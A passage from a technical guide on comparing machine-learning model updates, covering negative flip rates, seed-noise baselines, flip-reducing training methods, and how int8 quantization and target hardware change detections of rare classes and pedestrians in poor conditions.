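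Some researchers divide by the cases that the old model got right. *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026) describes *backward compatibility* as the share of those cases that the new model also gets right. This share is 120/160 = 75% at night in rain and 97% elsewhere.

### Flip rates on ImageNet

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) defined the negative flip rate for image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They paired publicly available ImageNet models, treating one as the old version and the other as its replacement, and found negative flips in every pair. Even when the far more accurate ResNet-152 replaced AlexNet, an early network, about 3% of the images went from correctly to incorrectly classified.

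They also trained pairs of their own. Their results are below, with positive flip rates worked out from the formula above:

| Update | Old error | New error | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network (ResNet-18), trained again | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50 | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% | 9.28% |
| ResNet-18 to DenseNet-161 | 30.24% | 22.86% | 4.03% | 11.41% |
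| Twice as many training images | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% | 8.91% |
| 1,000 classes instead of 500 | 19.30% | 23.65% | 8.05% | 3.70% |

Moving to ResNet-50 reduces the error rate by 4.4 points, but ResNet-50 gets about one image newly wrong for every two it corrects. The last row covers only images of the original 500 classes. The new model is worse on these overall because it has more wrong answers to choose from.

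The negative flip rate can never exceed the new model's error rate, so accurate models tend to have low flip rates whatever their developers do. To allow for this, Yan and colleagues also report a *relative* flip rate, which divides the measured rate by the rate expected if the two models' errors were unrelated:

relative flip rate = negative flip rate / ((1 − old error) × new error)

For the ResNet-18 trained twice, this ratio is 0.0644/(0.6976 × 0.3029) = 30%. In the running example, it is 71% at night in rain and 42% elsewhere, so the higher miss rate at night in rain explains only part of the higher flip rate there.

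More training data doesn't always bring fewer flips. In *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) retrained classifiers repeatedly, adding newly labelled images each time. Accuracy rose throughout, but the flip rate fell on a dataset with 10 classes and rose on one with 100. They then took 15 classes and cut the training images for seven of them from 500 to 100 each. With this imbalance, the flip rate rose as data accumulated, whereas it had fallen with balanced classes. They suggest that a network overfits to the few examples of a rare class, so its decisions there shift more with each retraining. They also cut the test images for the eight common classes to 10 each, so almost all the test images came from rare classes. The result therefore describes flips on rare classes, and the effect would be smaller on an ordinary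 test set.

### Flips that come from the random seed

The first row of the ImageNet table compares two models with the same architecture, data and training recipe. Only the randomness of training differed, yet 6.4% of the images flipped from right to wrong. Any flip count for a retrained candidate has to be compared with such a baseline, called the *noise floor*.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices) to study this randomness. Some test images were classified correctly in every run, others only in some. If a share p of runs misclassifies an image, the chance that one run gets it right and a second run gets it wrong is p(1 − p). The average of this value over all the images is the flip rate to expect from the seed alone.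 Calculated from Jordan's figures, this rate is about 2.1% for a classifier with an average accuracy of 94.4%.

These errors were almost independent of one another. One image was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If the two were independent, both would be correct in 21.97% of runs, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Flips of this kind mostly cancel out. The runs that scored best were lucky rather than better models. When Jordan split the test images in half and picked the quarter of runs that did best on one half, those runs were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

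However, Jordan found that runs did differ in real quality when the test images came from a different source than the training images. D'Amour and colleagues had found the same on corrupted images. Flips between seeds in a rare condition may therefore reflect a real loss.

To measure the floor, a team can retrain the reference model with the same recipe and several different seeds, then count the flips between those versions in each slice. Suppose it finds about 250 negative flips among ordinary pedestrians and 12 among pedestrians at night in rain. The candidate's 294 negative flips in the first slice are then only a little above the floor, but its 40 in the second are more than three times the floor. A significance test can assess whether chance could still explain 40 losses against 10 gains.

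Average recall limits how high the floor can be. If recall in a slice averages 80% across seeds, the average of p(1 − p) is at most 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%, or 32 expected flips among the 200 pedestrians. It reaches that maximum when every pedestrian is equally likely to be missed. For the other pedestrians, with 90% recall, the maximum is 9%. Hard conditions generally have more seed flips than easy ones, so a floor measured on the whole test set is too low for them.

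Reusing the same seed does not remove the problem. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that repeating an identical training run on CPUs gave identical models, but on GPUs the weights diverged within 100 steps and the finished models disagreed on a significant number of cases. Average accuracy also varies between seeds. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), which compared 500 seeds, accuracies around 90.5% and 91.0% were equally common.

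A candidate made by post-training quantization has no such floor, because the method involves no retraining. Its flips come from the conversion or from differences between chips. The team can still repeat the conversion with different range-setting images to measure how much the flips depend on the choice of images.

Medical statisticians have a similar check for individual patients. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) describes work by Riley and Collins, who refitted clinical risk models on 1,000 random resamples of their data and found that individual patients' risk estimates varied considerably between the refitted models. They recommend making such checks a routine part of model development.

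### Training methods that reduce flips

Yan and colleagues proposed *focal distillation*. Training still uses the correct labels, but adds a penalty when the new network's raw scores differ from the old network's. Raw scores are the numbers a network computes for each class before converting them to probabilities. In their main setting, the penalty is six times as heavy on images that the old network classified correctly. For the ResNet-18 trained twice, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the error rate slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Ordinary distillation, which weights all images equally, gave a flip rate of 3.90%. A much heavier weight on the correctly classified images raised both rates above their values without distillation, to 6.94% for flips and 33.55% for errors.

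The paper's other method is to use an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks trained from different random starts. This cancels some of the random differences between training runs. When the old and new models were each ensembles of 16 networks, the flip rate was 1.70% and the error rate was about 26%. However, the method requires the old model to be an ensemble too, and running 16 networks on every camera frame would be far too slow for most cars. A later method called ELODI trains a single network to imitate an ensemble.

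For updates that add data, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, took a weighted average of the old and new networks' weights:

weights = α × old + (1 − α) × new

The value α sets how much the old weights count in the average, so α = 0 gives the new model and α = 1 the old one. The tests used text classifiers, including one that sorts requests to a voice assistant. Increasing its training set from 1,000 to 1,500 requests raised accuracy from 81.8% to 83.4%, with 3.3% negative flips. Starting the retraining from the old weights reduced negative flips to 2.8%, and averaging the weights then reduced them to 1.4%, with accuracy still at 83.4%. Developers can choose α after training, so they can try several values without retraining. The averaging works only if the new model started from the old weights, because the average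 of two separately trained networks had poor accuracy. It also didn't help when the update added a fourth topic to a news classifier, where the negative flip rate was 3.6%, against 3.5% for plain retraining.

Negative flips are harder to avoid when retraining adds classes. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) adds a constant to the new classes' scores during training and removes it afterwards. The model must learn to score the correct old class above these raised scores, which leaves a wider margin once the constant is removed. The method also uses distillation from both the old model and a separately trained new one. On ImageNet, negative flips fell from 9.15% with plain retraining to 6.09%, with almost no change in overall error. Focal distillation and ELODI each gave about 7.6%.

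None of these results shows that flips fall in rare conditions, and work on deliberate attacks gives reason for doubt. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) studies images that an attacker alters slightly to cause an error. It counts a *robustness negative flip* when its attack on an image fails to fool the old model but fools the new one. The paper compares seven published classifiers designed to resist such attacks. Replacing one with a more robust one still produced these flips on about 2% to 6% of images.

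Angioni and colleagues then tried focal distillation. In one update, it cut ordinary negative flips from 3.3% to 1.1%, but robustness flips rose from 5% to 40%. Much of this increase probably came from further training on unaltered images, since a version that included attacked images had only 8% robustness flips. Their own method, which also penalizes lost robustness, reduced ordinary flips by 1.0 percentage point on average and robustness flips by 0.2 points. A team that trains against flips on daylight images should likewise check whether flips have increased on night images.

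Recent work applies flip counts to other kinds of system. *RAGFlip* (2026) counts the queries that fail after a change of search component, and *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026) does the same for searches that match text with images. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, limits the negative flip rate of a model that answers questions about images and must decline the unanswerable ones. One existing method lowered accuracy on 5,626 answerable questions by only 0.37 points, but this was the net result of 62 lost answers and 41 corrected ones. Zhang instead sets the threshold for declining so that the model loses at most 0.5% of answers on separate data. With that threshold, the model lost correct answers to 8 of the 5,626 questions.

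### Boxes and masks

A classifier gives one answer per image, so comparing two versions is simple. A detector returns a different list of boxes each time, and box 7 from the reference has no particular connection to box 7 from the candidate. The solution is to compare both lists with the labelled objects:

1. Drop every box that scores below the model's operating point.
2. Match the remaining boxes to the labelled objects, separately for each model.
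3. Record for each object whether each model found it, and count the flips.

*TIDE* (2020), a toolbox for analysing detection errors, matches each object to at most one box, which must have the right class and an IoU above 0.5. The score threshold in step 1 matters because evaluation programs commonly accept up to 100 boxes per image. Without it, a pedestrian could count as found because of a box with a score of 0.02, which the deployed system would ignore.

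*Differences in Detection* (Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher, 2026) presents a tool that sorts labelled objects into those found by both models, by only one or by neither. When it was used to compare two detectors on COCO, the one with the lower average score found objects that the other missed. The tool also classifies each miss by its likely cause, such as a wrong class, a badly placed box or no box. It doesn't cover false alarms, because they have no labelled object to link the two models' results. A workable substitute is to count the frames where the candidate model raises a false alarm and the reference model doesn't.

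There can be many flips even when the network hasn't changed. Zhou and Jia (2026), in *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors*, kept a detector's weights fixed and varied only the procedure that selects its final boxes. On crowd photographs with 7,246 labelled people, one procedure found 6,004 and another found 6,002. But the first found 154 people that the second missed, and it missed 152 that the second found.

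Some such flips come from how the program matches boxes to pedestrians. If two pedestrians overlap and each model draws one box around the pair, the program may assign the reference's box to one person and the candidate's to the other. It then records a negative and a positive flip, although both models found one person out of two. The IoU cutoff also creates flips, especially for small objects. For the 8-pixel-wide pedestrian in the earlier IoU example, a box 2 pixels off to the side is a hit and one 3 pixels off is a miss, so a one-pixel shift is enough to cause a negative flip. Repeating the count with a looser cutoff, such as 0.3, separates these cases from pedestrians the candidate no longer detects at all.

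The method of Theodoridis and colleagues also works for segmentation, in which the model marks the exact pixels of an object, if each object has its own mask. The only change is that IoU is computed on masks instead of boxes. If the model only assigns a class to every pixel, a team would do better to treat each pedestrian or tumour as one case and count it as found if the predicted pixels overlap it sufficiently. Large objects would dominate a count of flipped pixels. A pedestrian of 160 pixels in a one-megapixel image is 0.016% of the pixels, so losing that person entirely would hardly change the rate.

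### Weaknesses of the flip rate

The flip rate doesn't measure harm, because it weights all errors equally. A missed pedestrian 10 metres ahead counts the same as one on a distant pavement, and a score that falls from 0.51 to 0.49 counts the same as one that falls from 0.95 to 0.05. Computing the rate for each slice and listing the score changes helps.

It is also easy to lower the negative flip rate by making the new model imitate the old one, at the expense of improvements. As Yan and colleagues point out, a copy of the old model has no negative flips, but no improvements either. Focal distillation has a milder form of this problem. In the update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, it reduced negative flips from 4.89% to 2.92%, but the error rates imply that positive flips also fell, from 9.28% to 6.63%. The new model therefore avoided 2.0 percentage points of new mistakes but lost 2.7 points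 of corrections. If the reference model is already poor at night in rain, training the candidate to resemble it may preserve that weakness. Teams should therefore report both flip rates together.

Individual flips matter more when the same cases come back. Yan and colleagues had photo collections in mind, where users notice that updated software mislabels a picture it used to get right. A car never meets the same frame twice, so flips in driving are mainly useful for finding out what has gone wrong. For future pedestrians at night in rain, 40 losses with 10 gains imply the same recall as 30 losses with no gains, and recall determines how many the car will miss. In medicine, individual flips can matter in themselves, because patients return for follow-up scans, and a lung nodule that disappears from the report after a software update could be mistaken for recovery.

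Finally, some flips are label errors. Theodoridis and colleagues note that the COCO validation images have about 37,000 labelled objects in the original version and 41,000 and 47,000 in two later re-annotations. If an annotator labelled a signpost as a pedestrian and the reference made the same mistake, a candidate that correctly ignores the signpost gets a negative flip. The candidate can also miss an unlabelled object that the reference found, and no flip will be counted. Checking 334 negative flips by hand takes far less work than checking 10,000 labels, but correcting only those labels will bias the comparison towards the candidate. The team should also check the 500 positive flips, ideally without telling the annotators which model found the object.

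## How int8 quantization affects rare classes and poor conditions

Post-training quantization converts the reference model into an int8 candidate by rounding and clipping values inside the network, which slightly changes the output scores. Whether the candidate loses a particular pedestrian depends on how much that pedestrian's score changes and how far it was above the detection threshold in the reference model.

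### Which decisions can change

Suppose quantization moves each class score by at most e. In the worst case, the top score falls by e and the runner-up rises by e, so the gap between them shrinks by 2e. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so its answer can change only if the top two scores were less than 2e apart. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues, 2026) proves this rule and credits it to much older work on ranking items whose scores are uncertain by a fixed amount.

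Suppose quantization can shift each score by up to e = 0.3. A pedestrian in daylight scores 6.0 for "pedestrian" and 1.5 for "signpost", and the gap of 4.5 is too large for errors of this size to change the classification. A pedestrian at the edge of the headlights scores 2.1 for "pedestrian" and 1.7 for "signpost". After quantization those scores could be 1.8 and 2.0, and the model would classify the pedestrian as a signpost.

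Detectors and chest X-ray classifiers usually compare one score with a fixed threshold. If quantization changes each score by at most e, only scores within e of the threshold can cross it. With a threshold of 0.5 and an e of 0.05, if 2% of daytime pedestrians score between 0.50 and 0.55, quantization can lower daytime recall by at most 2 points. If 30 of the 200 pedestrians at night in rain score in that range, it can lower recall in that condition by up to 15 points.

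The cases at risk are therefore those with weak scores, such as distant, dark or half-hidden objects and classes with few training examples. Rarity matters only through its effect on the score, so a common class that the network barely recognizes is at risk, but not a rare one that it recognizes confidently.

The rule gives only an upper limit on how many decisions will change. If the errors are spread evenly between −e and +e, and the 30 scores evenly over their band, about a quarter of the scores (7 or 8 pedestrians) will drop below the threshold. Pedestrians with scores just below the threshold can also rise above it, and if there are 30 of those too, the gains and losses will roughly cancel. Recall falls only if scores drop on average or more pedestrians have scores just above the threshold than just below it.

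Zhou and colleagues point out that a change common to all scores leaves their ranking intact, so a general drop doesn't affect a classifier that picks the highest score. It does affect a detector with a fixed threshold.

Measuring e requires no labels, only running both models on the same images and comparing their scores. Zhou and colleagues use such a comparison to find how large a margin the quantized model's answer needs to be trustworthy, then send doubtful inputs to the full-precision model. Their experiments mostly used 4-bit weights, which changed about 3% to 6% of fine-tuned classifiers' answers. A car may not have the computing power to fall back on the full-precision model, but its developers can use the same measurement before release. They can rank unlabelled night images by how close their scores are to the threshold and inspect the closest first.

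*CropCop* (Ahmed and Abbas, 2026), a paper on a plant disease classifier, provides some direct support for the rule. When Ahmed and Abbas exported their int8 model to the file format used on phones, 6 of 16,363 predictions changed. In all six, the scores of the top two classes were less than 0.13 apart, and the top score was at most 0.53.

### Clipping on unfamiliar images

This argument assumes that e is the same for every image, which may not be true. Static int8 conversion fixes the activation ranges using the range-setting data. If those images were all taken in daytime, the ranges may not fit night images.

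In the earlier layer, whose values ran from −1.0 to 4.1 in steps of 0.02, headlights on a wet road might produce values of 6 and 9. Both would become 4.1 after quantization, so the later layers would receive the same value for each. A very dark image might produce values only from 0 to 0.2 at that layer, leaving 11 integer levels to represent the whole image. An e measured on daytime images would not cover either case.

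Engineers can check for clipping by running night images through the converted network, measuring the share of values at each layer that hit the top or bottom of the int8 range, and comparing it with the share for daytime images. This check needs no labels either.

In *Moving Like a Human*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026) quantized a small detector that finds people in drone video. They first set the activation ranges with a moving average, which smooths out extreme values. This clipped the rare large values in the output that encodes box size, and the conversion gave no error message. Average precision, at a lenient IoU cutoff of 0.25, was 0.361. Setting the ranges from the smallest and largest recorded values raised it to 0.694, within 0.008 of the floating-point model.

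The detector calculates the side of a box as 8 × exp(output) pixels, so if quantization clipped the output at 1.5, no box could be taller than 36 pixels, however close the person was.

Shin reports an apparently opposite result. Two software toolchains converted the image-processing front half of DETR, a detector, to int8 and left most or all of its second half, a transformer (the type of network also used in language models), in floating point. With the toolchain that set the int8 range from the smallest and largest values, mAP fell from 0.421 to 0.265. With the one that used a moving average, mAP was essentially unchanged, going from 0.438 to 0.439. Shin attributes the drop to a single extreme value that stretched the range and made the int8 steps too coarse for the other values. That is plausible, but the toolchains also differed in how they sized the range-setting images, and one evaluation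 used 5,000 images and the other 500.

In a third example, from *FALCON* (Que, Liu and Yao, 2026), the largest value at one layer of a driving network was 206.6, although 99.9% of the values were below 6.0. When the network was converted with a range that covered every value, most values shared only about five integer levels. Que and colleagues clipped the layer at 32 instead, which left about 24 levels between 0 and 6, and the network worked.

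Neither method is always right, because extreme values encoded the size of large boxes in the drone detector but almost nothing in the driving network. The difficult case for a safety test is an extreme value that matters only in rare scenes, because clipping it appears to improve results on ordinary images.

### Noise, blur and degraded range-setting images

An obvious remedy is to include images of poor conditions in the data used to set the int8 ranges. Karimov and colleagues tested this on five sizes of YOLO12, a fast object detector, using COCO photographs. They made two int8 versions of each size, one with ranges set from 1,000 clean images and the other from a mixture in which half the images were clean and half were artificially degraded with noise, blur, low contrast or heavy compression.

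On clean test images, int8 conversion cost the smallest model 7.2 points of mAP and the largest 3.1. (The paper gives this as "3–7%", but these are points. Relative to the full-precision score, the losses are 18% and 6%.) For the degraded images, Karimov and colleagues report each model's drop from its own clean score. Multiplying these out gives the cost of int8 in each condition, in points of mAP, for the versions with clean range-setting data:

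| Model size | Clean | Low noise | Medium noise | Medium blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 7.2 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| Small | 6.5 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Medium | 3.7 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Large | 2.7 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Extra-large | 3.1 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 4.4 |

Int8 conversion reduced mAP more under low noise than on clean images for four of the five models, while under blur the reduction was smaller for four of the five. Under medium noise, the losses in mAP points show no clear pattern, partly because the small models' accuracy was already low before conversion. The nano model's full-precision mAP, for example, had fallen from 0.405 to 0.165. Int8 conversion therefore seems to make these detectors somewhat more sensitive to noise, but the results don't show that quantized models are fragile in poor conditions generally.

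The mixed range-setting data gave no consistent benefit. The paper's main exception is the extra-large model, whose relative drops were smaller with mixed data, but that version started 1.7 points lower on clean images. The two versions' absolute scores were level under low noise, blur and mixed degradation, and the mixed-data version was ahead only under medium noise, by 2.2 points.

In their results for both the medium and the large model, the two int8 versions had the same mAP on clean images to four decimal places. Under low noise, setting the ranges with mixed data made the medium model about 2.3 points worse and the large model about 2.8 points better. If these figures aren't misprints, the choice of range-setting images can considerably improve or worsen results in poor conditions without changing the clean score.

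This is also a weak test of the clipping problem, because blur and low contrast tend to shrink activations rather than push them out of range, and the degradations included neither darkness nor headlights. There is therefore no strong evidence for or against adding night images to the range-setting data. A team that adds them should compare the models quantized with and without them on a night test set.

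### Road users at int8

Karjol and Hanna converted three detectors trained on BDD100K driving images. One was large, and the other two were the same small network, trained either in the ordinary way or by distillation from the large one. All were static post-training conversions, run on a desktop graphics card. The scores before and after were:

| Detector | mAP50 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
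| Large | 0.595 → 0.456 | 0.718 → 0.546 | 0.554 → 0.416 |
| Small, ordinary training | 0.533 → 0.502 | 0.633 → 0.653 | 0.480 → 0.421 |
| Small, distilled | 0.532 → 0.502 | 0.716 → 0.748 | 0.483 → 0.423 |

The large detector lost 23% of its mAP and is unfit for release in this form. The distilled one lost only 5.6%, and Karjol and Hanna present it as the solution, stressing its few false alarms. But its recall fell by 6 points. For every 1,000 real objects, it found 483 before conversion and 423 after, while its false alarms fell from about 192 to 142. That may well be a bad trade for a system meant to protect pedestrians, and a summary that gives only mAP and precision would not show the loss in recall.

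The paper also concludes that accurate detection on cheap hardware requires distillation. Its own figures don't show that distillation reduces quantization loss, because the small detector with ordinary training lost 5.8%, practically the same as the distilled one. Distillation did improve precision, both before and after conversion. Model size is the more obvious difference between the detectors that survived conversion and the one that didn't, but smaller models don't always lose less. In the YOLO12 tests, the larger models lost less.

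The study doesn't show whether the conversion hurt cyclists more than cars. It reports separate scores for pedestrians (0.613 for the distilled detector), cyclists (0.450) and motorcyclists (0.440), but only at full precision. The 6-point fall in recall is an average over all classes.

Que and colleagues did report road users after conversion, on the chip that would run the model. Their network divides the space around a car into small cubes and labels each one as free or as part of some kind of object. The score for a class is the IoU between its predicted and true cubes. On the full validation set of the Occ3D-nuScenes driving data, the results in percent were:

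| Class | Full precision | Int8 on the chip | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all classes | 32.2 | 29.9 | 93% |
| Pedestrian | 16.8 | 12.9 | 77% |
| Motorcycle | 14.4 | 11.1 | 77% |
| Bicycle | 11.5 | 5.5 | 48% |

This is the clearest case of an average hiding a loss on vulnerable road users. The mean score kept 93% of its value, while the bicycle score fell by more than half. Que and colleagues found that the converted network labels 49% of true bicycle cubes as free space and only 6% as bicycle. They conclude that thin structures vanish and that quantization makes this worse. The network was already poor at recognizing bicycles before conversion, as we would expect from the margin argument for a class that loses so much. They acknowledge that no version of the network is good enough for emergency braking.

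Their night result is harder to use. The int8 network scored 30.3 by day and 16.8 at night, but they give no full-precision score at night, so the gap may have little to do with quantization. They attribute it to the network itself, because changing the clipping limit from 16 to 64 changed the night score by at most 0.7 points, but that test rules out only one setting at one layer. Measuring the effect of int8 at night would require running both versions on the same night images.

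Quantization can also reduce accuracy on small objects more than overall accuracy. When Shin quantized all of DETR, including the transformer, mAP on COCO fell by 43%, from 0.421 to 0.240, while mAP on small objects fell by 77% to 85%. Leaving the transformer's attention-score calculations in floating point, as is commonly recommended, recovered only 0.004 mAP. Quantizing either half of the network alone did nearly as much damage as quantizing both, so leaving one half in floating point would not have prevented most of the loss.

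### Rare classes and uneven losses

The idea that compression reduces accuracy more for some classes than for others goes back to *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019). They studied both quantization and *pruning*, which sets a share of the weights to zero. For each compression setting, they trained 30 ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet and tested whether accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes had shifted relative to the overall average.

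| Version | Accuracy | Classes with a significant shift |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 76.68% | – |
| 16-bit floating point | 76.65% | 58 |
| Int8 throughout | 76.46% | 119 |
| Int8 weights, dynamic ranges | 76.10% | 144 |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 |
| 90% of weights pruned | 72.60% | 637 |

With 1,000 tests at the 5% level, about 50 classes would show a shift by chance. The 16-bit version had close to that number, while the int8 version had 119, although its average accuracy fell by only 0.22 points. Some of those 119 classes gained, but the average loss was larger than the average gain.

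Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantization harms classes less unevenly than pruning does. This is true of heavy pruning, but a model with 30% of its weights pruned had the same overall accuracy as the int8 model, and its accuracy shifted on fewer classes. ImageNet's classes are of similar size, so the study shows that the harm is uneven across classes but not that rare classes are harmed.

The group also collected images on which the pruned and unpruned networks usually disagreed. The unpruned networks got only 40% of these right, against 77% of all test images. When 85 people described a sample of them, 44% of the images required fine distinctions between similar classes, compared with 9% of other images. This suggests that compression tends to change answers that were already doubtful. Int8 quantization had 2,093 such images out of 50,000, but the nearly lossless 16-bit version had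 2,019, so most of the int8 disagreements probably reflect differences between training runs rather than the effect of quantization.

Ahmed and Abbas offer a better test of rarity, using plant photographs with the kind of class imbalance common in medicine. The largest of the 120 classes has 4,248 images and the smallest has 28. Going from a large floating-point network to a small int8 one lowered accuracy only from 98.51% to 98.46%, but F1 fell by an average of 2.6 points in the 17 classes with fewer than 100 training images and 2.8 points in the 12 classes with 100 to 199. F1 barely changed in classes with more images.

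Quantization was not the main cause of this loss, so the result is not proof that int8 harms rare classes. Ahmed and Abbas also tested the small network before converting it to int8. Replacing the large network with the small one accounted for 0.60 points of the 0.64-point fall in F1 averaged over all classes. The int8 conversion lowered F1 by about 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.10 to a gain of 0.02, and changed about 8 of 16,363 predictions. A team that changes the architecture and the number format in one update should also test the intermediate version so that it knows which step to fix.

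The dynamic conversion, which did so little damage, recalculated its activation ranges for each image. Two static versions, which used ranges fixed in advance from calibration images, did somewhat worse. They changed about 0.3% of predictions on validation images, five times as many as the dynamic version, and the one calibrated on fewer images failed the quality criterion that Ahmed and Abbas had set beforehand.

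Quantizing the final score can also cause errors in medical classifiers. *QureRadEmbed*, one of the chest X-ray models described earlier, flags a compression fracture when the score exceeds 0.0125. Suppose a converted network also outputs its scores as 8-bit integers covering 0 to 1. Neighbouring scores are then 0.0039 apart, and the nearest ones to the threshold are 0.0118 and 0.0157. Any unrounded score between 0.0125 and 0.0137 would round down to 0.0118, so the classifier would not flag a fracture. At the threshold of 0.0066 for demineralization, rounding up would add false alarms. Findings with thresholds near 0.5 would hardly be affected. Keeping the last step in floating point avoids the problem and adds almost no computation.

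### Four-bit weights and deliberately fragile networks

Losses in poor conditions are easier to see at lower precision. *Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026) tested image classifiers with weights stored in 4 bits, which allow 16 values, compared with 256 for int8. For one transformer, accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs fell by 0.9 points, from 79.9% to 78.9%. On images with severely reduced contrast it fell by 5.6 points, from 39.5% to 33.8%, and under three kinds of heavy noise it fell by about 4 points. Training a small correction to the last layer, using only clean images, recovered 2.7 of the 5.6 points lost on low-contrast images.

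These are selected worst cases, so the typical loss is smaller, and none of these sizes carry over to int8. However, only the weights were quantized and no activations were clipped, so the result still shows that rounding alone can cause much larger losses in poor conditions than on clean images.

Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues also list a ResNet-50 that lost only 0.15 points under one kind of heavy noise, but its file shrank by just 7%, from 97.8 to 91.0 megabytes. Most of its weights must have stayed in their original format, so this result doesn't show how well a ResNet-50 withstands 4-bit quantization.

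Frank and Ardis (2025), in *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization*, deliberately trained networks to do well at full precision and badly once quantized. They trained each network together with a companion program that chose the precision of every layer for each image. Several of the networks lost between 10% and 65% in accuracy, while networks trained to withstand quantization lost under 2%. Ordinary training doesn't aim for this failure, so these figures don't predict how much accuracy a normal int8 model would lose. But they show that good results at full precision don't guarantee good results after quantization, which matters to a company that buys its networks from a supplier.

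### When int8 looks lossless

Several of these studies found almost no loss from int8. Shin measured a fall in accuracy of 0.12 points for an ImageNet classifier, Hooker and colleagues 0.22 points for ResNet-50, and Ahmed and Abbas 0.006 points on plants. These results are credible and suggest that convolutional classifiers usually convert well. However, all three studies measured accuracy on test images much like the training images. Only the plant study also gave each class equal weight, and none of the three figures covers poor light or weather. The figures are also net changes, so many more individual predictions may have flipped from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

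Other choices in the test setup can easily hide effects this small. Shin found that changing how the images were resized and cropped shifted accuracy by 1.07 points, nine times the effect of quantization. Testing on 1,000 images instead of all 50,000 raised measured accuracy by 9.8 points on average and reversed the sign of three of the measured quantization effects.

Sometimes a model loses no accuracy because little or none of it was quantized. In Shin's DETR comparison, mAP rose by 0.001 with the second toolchain, but that toolchain had converted only the front half and one block of the transformer to int8. The rest ran in floating point on an ordinary processor, and each image took about a second.

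Karimov and colleagues tested dynamic as well as static 8-bit versions of the five YOLO12 models. All five dynamic versions had the same mAP as their full-precision counterparts, to four decimal places, and the same relative drops on degraded images. Even the 16-bit versions differed slightly from full precision. Real 8-bit rounding would almost certainly have changed something, so the conversion may not have taken effect. Comparing raw scores before looking at accuracy is a quick way to catch this problem. If the scores are identical on every image, the candidate is probably the same model as the reference.

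### Why the test has to run on the target chip

Even a correctly quantized model can produce different predictions on different hardware. Shin ran one int8 ResNet-50 file, with the same scales throughout, on five pairs of devices and counted how many of 1,000 images got the same top prediction on both devices in each pair. In full precision, all 1,000 matched on every pair. In int8, all 1,000 matched on one pair, and 958 to 965 matched on the other four.

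The pair that agreed fully used the same *integer kernel*, the routine that carries out the integer arithmetic. The others used different kernels, which round differently when they rescale the sums to 8 bits. Physical similarity made no difference, as two ordinary processors with different kernels disagreed as often as a processor and a graphics chip did.

Average accuracy did not reveal this. On one Nvidia board, accuracy was 75.0% on the processor and 76.2% on the graphics chip, yet the two disagreed on 39 images. By the margin argument, these should mostly be images with close scores, and a slice with many weakly scored objects would have more disagreement than the 4% average. Shin did not break the results down this way. The finding also affects cars that run the same network on two different chips as a cross-check, because some disagreements will come from rounding rather than faults.

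One proposed fix is to restrict the scales to powers of two, so that rescaling becomes a shift of the binary digits. In work on language models, this produced identical results across two kernels on a single graphics chip. When Shin tried it between two processors, however, agreement fell from 958 images to 919 with one way of rounding the scales and to 869 with another.

Chip makers' own software can do much worse damage. Many accelerators come with a compiler designed to do the quantization itself. Shin gave Qualcomm's toolchain a ResNet-50 that was already quantized. The model compiled and ran without errors, but the chip did not use the supplied scales, and accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.005. The same file scored 0.753 on a desktop processor. The chip also worked properly with other versions of the model, scoring 0.745 with the floating-point version and 0.735 after Qualcomm's own quantization.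 A compiler from another maker, DEEPX, rejected the same kind of file with an error message, which is safer. With DEEPX's own quantization, the model scored 0.766.

A team that runs a few hundred labelled images on the chip will notice an accuracy of 0.005, but one that tests only on a desktop machine will miss it. A milder fault of the same kind, such as a slightly wrong range in one layer, is more worrying because it could leave average accuracy intact and lower accuracy only at night. Since the compiler may choose the ranges, a new compiler version can change the model even when the network and its weights stay the same. The team should therefore repeat the regression test whenever the compiler version changes.

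Shin tested one unit of each device, and some ran different software versions, though version differences alone didn't change any full-precision answer. The exact disagreement rates may not hold for other networks or chips. A team can measure its own by running the same frozen images through the desktop version and the chip, saving both sets of scores, and counting the flips in each slice.

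## Choosing the conditions to test separately

Comparing two models slice by slice only shows losses in slices that someone has defined. In the running example, a team could define "pedestrians at night in rain" because the dataset recorded time of day and weather. It could also have reached that slice by listing the situations where missing a pedestrian is most dangerous, by having an algorithm group images the model does badly on, or by darkening daytime images and adding rain. Each approach finds weak spots that the others miss.

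### Recorded attributes

The simplest slices use information stored with each image, such as the weather, the scanner model or the patient's age. Other slices use the labels, for example the height of a pedestrian's bounding box, which roughly indicates distance. These slices have a clear meaning, and a team can define them the same way for every release.

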